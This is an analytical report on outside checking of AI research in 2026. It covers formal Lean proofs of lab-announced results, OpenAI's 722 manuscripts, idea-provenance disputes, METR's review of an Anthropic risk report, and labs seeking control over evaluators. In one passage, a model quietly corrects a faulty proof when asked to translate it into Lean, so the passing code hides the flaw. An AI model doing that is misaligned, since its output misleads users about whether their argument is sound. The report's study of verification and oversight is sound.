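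If all models repeat the same ideas, a laboratory cannot get more varied ideas by using several of them. Jiang and colleagues argued in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that models from different companies have come to write very similar text. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Because a method for making word choice more varied had hardly helped, they concluded that developers would have to change how they train models.

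Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. They found one favourite metaphor for time and many rare alternatives, instead of two groups. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, and some answers offered several metaphors. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tried.

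Their more serious objection is that answers to the same question can score as similar even when they express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues used a score that is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same meaning, and treated answers above 0.8 as strongly alike. They compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, and found that 20% to 32% of them also scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the objection does not explain all of the similarity. Nobody had collected human answers to the same questions, so it is unclear whether people would have been more varied.

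The objection may also apply to the figure of 200 distinct ideas out of 4,000. Si and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.8 and counted any idea that scored above it as a repeat. They chose the threshold after looking at examples and calculated the scores with different software, so the error rates found by Schaeffer and colleagues do not apply directly. Even if a third of the discarded ideas had been distinct, most of the model's ideas would still have been repeats.

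Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the models' answers more varied, and a laboratory could do this without retraining anything. Mixing models looks less promising on this evidence, because the river metaphor dominated a pool that already included models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. But these answers were metaphors rather than research ideas, and a prompt that produces unusual metaphors might produce unusual experiments that don't work.

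Chen and colleagues came closer to testing this on research. By default, their agents mostly followed the dominant published approach. Of the methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and 95% of those for power-seeking used one family of techniques. Chen and colleagues then let agents test a method only if another model judged it sufficiently surprising. With this rule, the novelty rating of the winning method for flattery rose from 39 to 64 out of 100, compared with 36 for the human ideas.

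The agents scored as well or better under this rule on the tests they were trying to improve. In simulated conversations, which were a broader check, the more novel method did much better against power-seeking and worse against flattery. Across all ten failures, agents that explored more widely did not get better results. Variety may have had little value here because the problems were well known and already had good solutions. It should matter more when the standard approach has stopped working, which the experiment did not test.

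Chen and colleagues attribute the sameness to the literature the agents read. If they are right, publishing can both supply a field with ideas and make its ideas more alike. An experiment with human programmers supports this. *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) describes a programming contest on a problem in computational biology. Some of the 733 participants could see and reuse one another's solutions during the contest, while others could not see them until it was over.

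Early sharing led people to concentrate on improving approaches that were already doing well. It also raised average performance, even though fewer people took part and they put in less effort. People who worked without seeing other solutions tried a wider range of approaches and got more varied results.

Early sharing should reduce agents' effort less than it reduced people's, because agents do not get discouraged when a competitor can copy their work. It could still narrow the range of methods they try. Chen and colleagues' agents read one another's results on a shared forum, and removing it cut their score on flattery from 23.3% to 17.1%, again in single runs. The variety of their methods shrank as a run went on. A laboratory could have separate groups of agents work without contact for a while and then compare results, but the groups would still share a model and the same published papers.

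Outsiders could add variety that such a laboratory cannot easily create for itself, especially if they have not spent months reading its work. Easier access to engineered mice brought in new people and a wider range of topics, which seems to conflict with the idea that seeing others' work narrows research. But the mice were a finished tool with many uses, while the programmers were sharing partial solutions to a single problem. If this difference explains the results, the risk of narrowing comes from publishing every intermediate result on how to train the next model, which could lead competing laboratories to try the same things.

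## Cases where outsiders supplied or checked AI research

In 2026, AI laboratories and their staff announced results in mathematics and biology and made claims about their own models, and outsiders tried to check them. How much they could add depended on the kind of result. A computer can check a mathematical proof but can't determine whether a laboratory's agents got an idea from somebody else. Few outsiders can check a company's claims about its own progress, because the evidence is inside the company.

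### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof is computer code, in a language such as Lean, that lets a program check every step of an argument. The largest mathematical announcements of the autumn all came with at least some formal proofs.

| Announced in 2026 | Result | Formal proof | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes equations, for a fluid under an outside force (OpenAI) | Yes | The code differs from the written proof |
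| 6 October | 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results (OpenAI) | For about 42% of the main results | OpenAI has withdrawn three, and others have needed correction |
| 26 October | Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | Yes | Five invited physicists accept it, but the written proof is private |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | Yes | Independent checkers accept it, but nobody fully understands it |
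| 20 November | Navier–Stokes equations, with no outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | Yes, but with a numerical part still unreleased | No known outside check |

The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had the quickest and most thorough check. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. He wrote no full paper but released 17 million lines of Lean code. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, he did not say which version of Claude he had used.

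Reading the code at a line a second, day and night, would take a person more than six months. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks it instead, starting from a few logical axioms and rejecting any step that doesn't follow. The kernel has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of it exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

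A day after the announcement, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked that the formal statement, which Mathlib already contained and experts had vetted, really is the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file. Two separate tools then confirmed that his theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. In one check, a rebuild on a machine without a network connection exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte file.

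Outsiders confirmed within about a day a proof that no person could have refereed, and hardly any of them needed to understand it. The check was quick because people outside Anthropic had already written and published the library, the statement and the rival checkers, so the case does not show that a laboratory with good agents can do without a research community. Alpöge's proof also builds on Mathlib. Anthropic's agents could perhaps have written a new checker, but it would have convinced fewer people, since the company would have been vouching for its own result.

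Mathematicians still have to work out why the hypothesis is true. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that someone who checks an ordinary paper line by line should come to understand it deeply. Here a computer did the checking, and he still had to work to understand the proof. Alpöge is in a similar position, and conceded that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still lists the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two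 years.

### What the checker leaves to people

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, came with a written paper and Lean code. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company said an internal system had shown that a fluid's motion can develop a singularity, a point where the smooth solution breaks down. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), as many as 10,000 agents worked on the proof for about 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17 hours.

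Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the code with the paper and found that they do not match. They use a school-level example to show how this can happen. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x + 1)(x − 1)². They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted it, so a user who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the faulty proof was sound.

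The mismatch in OpenAI's work is more technical. At one point the paper bounds the size of a function and its derivatives by using four further derivatives of another function. The closest Lean code needs five, so it proves a weaker bound, and it uses a different calculation. Elsewhere both the bound and the argument for it differ. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the formal check does not cover the paper that mathematicians are reading to find out how the proof works. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such papers need the same peer review as any other. They also argue that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, though a program might still do well on most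 papers because their argument concerns only the worst case.

People must also judge whether the theorem in the code is the one they wanted. That was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had agreed on the formal statement beforehand. It was harder for Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI said a model had proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is half of another Clay Institute prize problem. Five outside physicists checked whether about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which remained private.

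Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, objected almost at once in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. The official description of the problem rules out a weak kind of existence proof unless its author also establishes certain properties of the resulting theory. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is the kind that the description rules out. If he is right, the announcement could be misleading even if every line of the code is correct. Settling the dispute takes people who know why the description includes this condition, because running the kernel again cannot settle it. The physicist Edward Witten, one of the problem's authors, told Mint that the proof was a very important milestone but was unlikely to change how physicists work.

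That is a judgement about importance, which Lean does not measure either. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, for example, depends on an outside force acting on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force but doesn't require one. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University later claimed that a fluid can break down without one, which would be the stronger result if it holds up.

Formal proof could replace the part of peer review that checks whether a theorem is true, and would do it better, because a tired referee may skim a tedious passage, while a proof checker's kernel verifies every step. But referees also judge whether a result is new, whether it matters and whether its authors have credited the people whose work they used. Most AI research would gain little from formal proof, because its evidence comes from experiments rather than proofs.

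### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

Most of the results in OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics manuscripts had no formal proof. If each of the 372 groups of manuscripts has one main result, about 216 of those results lacked one. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said that the average result had taken computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that those without formal proofs might contain errors.

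Less than 24 hours after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Outside experts had found a significant mistake, according to Infobae, and other manuscripts later needed corrections because their conclusions did not hold. By publishing its results, a laboratory with some of the best agents in the world got useful criticism almost immediately, at no charge. The manuscripts range from number theory to statistical physics, and hiring a specialist for every topic would have been hard.

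Criticizing the work took experts considerable effort. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in The Conversation's *Matematicalipse* that a senior colleague had tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it incomprehensible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, though Hector Pasten in Chile thought the ones he had looked at were better at citing other people's work. If an expert needed 40 hours to check each main result, the 216 without formal proofs would take 8,640 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Some mathematicians may refuse to do it. The Association for Human Mathematics has asked its colleagues to stop collaborating with OpenAI.

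Agents could do some of this reading, but their opinions are not yet reliable enough to use without checking. When Lee asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent results, the model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite before a full expert audit. That verdict may have been too harsh, whereas the AI reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues were lenient about papers that experts rejected.

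The release gives little information about how often OpenAI's model succeeds. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. We can't get a success rate by dividing the 372 groups of results by 4,000, which gives 9%, because a group of results is not the same as a problem, the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI thought too minor to publish, and some of the published solutions may be wrong.

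The three withdrawals do not give an error rate either. They are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but if experts had closely read only 30 by then, the three would be 10% of those. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which number in the thousands. He also regards any claim that a single agent solved a problem from a single prompt as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. An advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts and computing power, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave an average for the computing power and withheld the prompts.

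### Where the ideas came from

Lean does not record who thought of an argument. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent almost a year on problems closely related to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, with help from Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they made a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved, and that these rumours and its internal model's progress led it to try all the open ones. Its agents had a Navier–Stokes solution by 5 September.

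Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained their drafts. He says the company told him the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer his question about training. OpenAI later said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it was public. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Buckmaster said he was not making an accusation.

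Even by OpenAI's own account, outsiders supplied the valuable news that such a problem might now be solvable. The company's researchers had not expected the model to solve any of these problems, yet after hearing the rumours OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing power. The disclosure examples in the economic models assumed that a competitor needed a paper to copy an idea, but here a rumour may have been enough. Alternatively, the model might have solved the problem whenever somebody asked it to, in which case the rumour affected only the timing.

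A dispute in biology is harder to judge because no program can check the result. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

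Both accounts could be true, because Claude may have made a real contribution to a discovery that depended on the group's findings. An experiment could confirm that the enzymes work as Anthropic described, but it would not show how much of the idea came from Copenhagen. A better test would compare what the group told Claude with what Claude produced afterwards, and then check whether the same model could reach the result without that information. Anthropic is best placed to do this. If the findings were unpublished, even a referee who had read every paper on enzymes would not have recognised them, and only the people who had done the work could have objected.

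Cases like these become public when somebody recognises their own work, is willing to complain and finds an interested reporter. They can't show how often laboratories' models draw on outsiders' unpublished ideas, because most people whose half-finished idea had helped improve a model would have no way of knowing.

The possibility alone gives researchers a reason to say less. Woit relayed an account of an invitation-only workshop at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in California, where some panels were open only to academics. Many participants reportedly feared that people connected with the laboratories would take their ideas and develop them with better models and more computing power. The account is second-hand and unconfirmed, so it is weak evidence of what the physicists thought, but the Navier–Stokes case makes the fear easy to understand.

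If such caution spread, academics would stop talking to laboratories before laboratories lost access to papers. Laboratories already have a reason to stop publishing, because others can free-ride on their work, and the fear of losing ideas would make academics more secretive too.

### Claims about a laboratory's own progress

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report, using some non-public material, and found in May that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

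METR's main objection was to a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR thought its framing made the answers less reliable. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More seriously, the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since indicated that the model could not do the research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it automating any of them. In the Navier–Stokes paper too, the conclusion is probably right but the published argument had not been properly checked. An unsound argument matters more in a risk report, because a company will want to use the same method on its next model, and a survey that was right about a weak model could lead to the same conclusion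 about a dangerous one. METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and evidence that would give earlier warning. When it assessed Anthropic again in the autumn, it found much faster progress.

Outsiders can also compare different companies' models under the same conditions. On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of interactive environments that people can always solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported 62.7% with one harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions, and 99.9% with another. The lower score comes from a standard harness that favours no company, and the foundation treats it as the like-for-like figure. For the higher score, the foundation used features that OpenAI had designed for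 managing the information a model keeps available during a task.

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, which fairly describes its higher score of 99.9%. Customers who will use OpenAI's features may care most about that score. But if they compared it with another company's result on the standard harness, the difference would partly reflect the software. Readers who saw only the 99.9% could not have known how much of the performance depended on the harness.

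### Hiring the few checkers a laboratory needs

A laboratory might reply that it can pay a few excellent critics to find its mistakes and doesn't need a whole research community. There is some evidence for this. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where the function equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the important zeros lie on a single line. Claude raised the share known to lie on that line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the argument, Claude produced a formal proof, and two outside specialists examined the paper at short notice. OpenAI took a similar approach in October with a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard some computing problems are. According to Engadget's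 *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the people OpenAI asked to examine the disproof include the scientists who proposed the hypothesis.

The experts a laboratory chooses are probably the best people to ask, but it can't always know in advance who will notice a problem. OpenAI's panel of five physicists accepted the Yang–Mills statement, and Woit, whom the company had not chosen, objected to it. Bastounis and colleagues were not on any such panel when they compared the Navier–Stokes code with the paper. Woit also reports that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using agents to turn it into written explanations and making them public, while the five physicists kept the original to themselves.

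Suppose, as an invented example, that each hired expert has a 20% chance of spotting a particular flaw and each ordinary reader has a 2% chance. If readers miss things independently, five experts find the flaw 67% of the time, about as often as 55 ordinary readers. With 500 ordinary readers, somebody almost certainly finds it. But if the paper is so badly written that only ten outsiders finish it, they find the flaw 18% of the time, and the laboratory does much better with its five experts. Publishing therefore provides the most checking for results that many people are willing and able to read. The experts' advantage shrinks if they all share the same background, because they will tend to miss the same things.

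Hired checkers are also more useful for correcting a laboratory's mistakes than for convincing anyone else. To convince others, they must be free to publish what the laboratory would prefer to hide. In October 2026, Reuters reported, citing two people who knew about the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what outside evaluators could publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Both companies had promised evaluators independence the month before, but they worried that people working inside a laboratory might take its secrets to a competitor.

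The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. A firm new to the work needs Anthropic's approval for its reports until it is familiar with the company's models. OpenAI denied wanting to sign off on entire reports, though it normally takes out confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts. One of the two sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

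A right to disclose large cuts is useful because it lets readers know that something is missing, but they still can't tell whether the missing part would have changed their minds. The companies also discussed having their staff watch the evaluators and forbidding evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The second rule would make it harder for secrets to spread, but it would also stop an evaluator from directly comparing two companies by working inside both over the same period. ARC Prize could give Astra a score directly comparable with those of other models because it tests models from competing companies under the same conditions.
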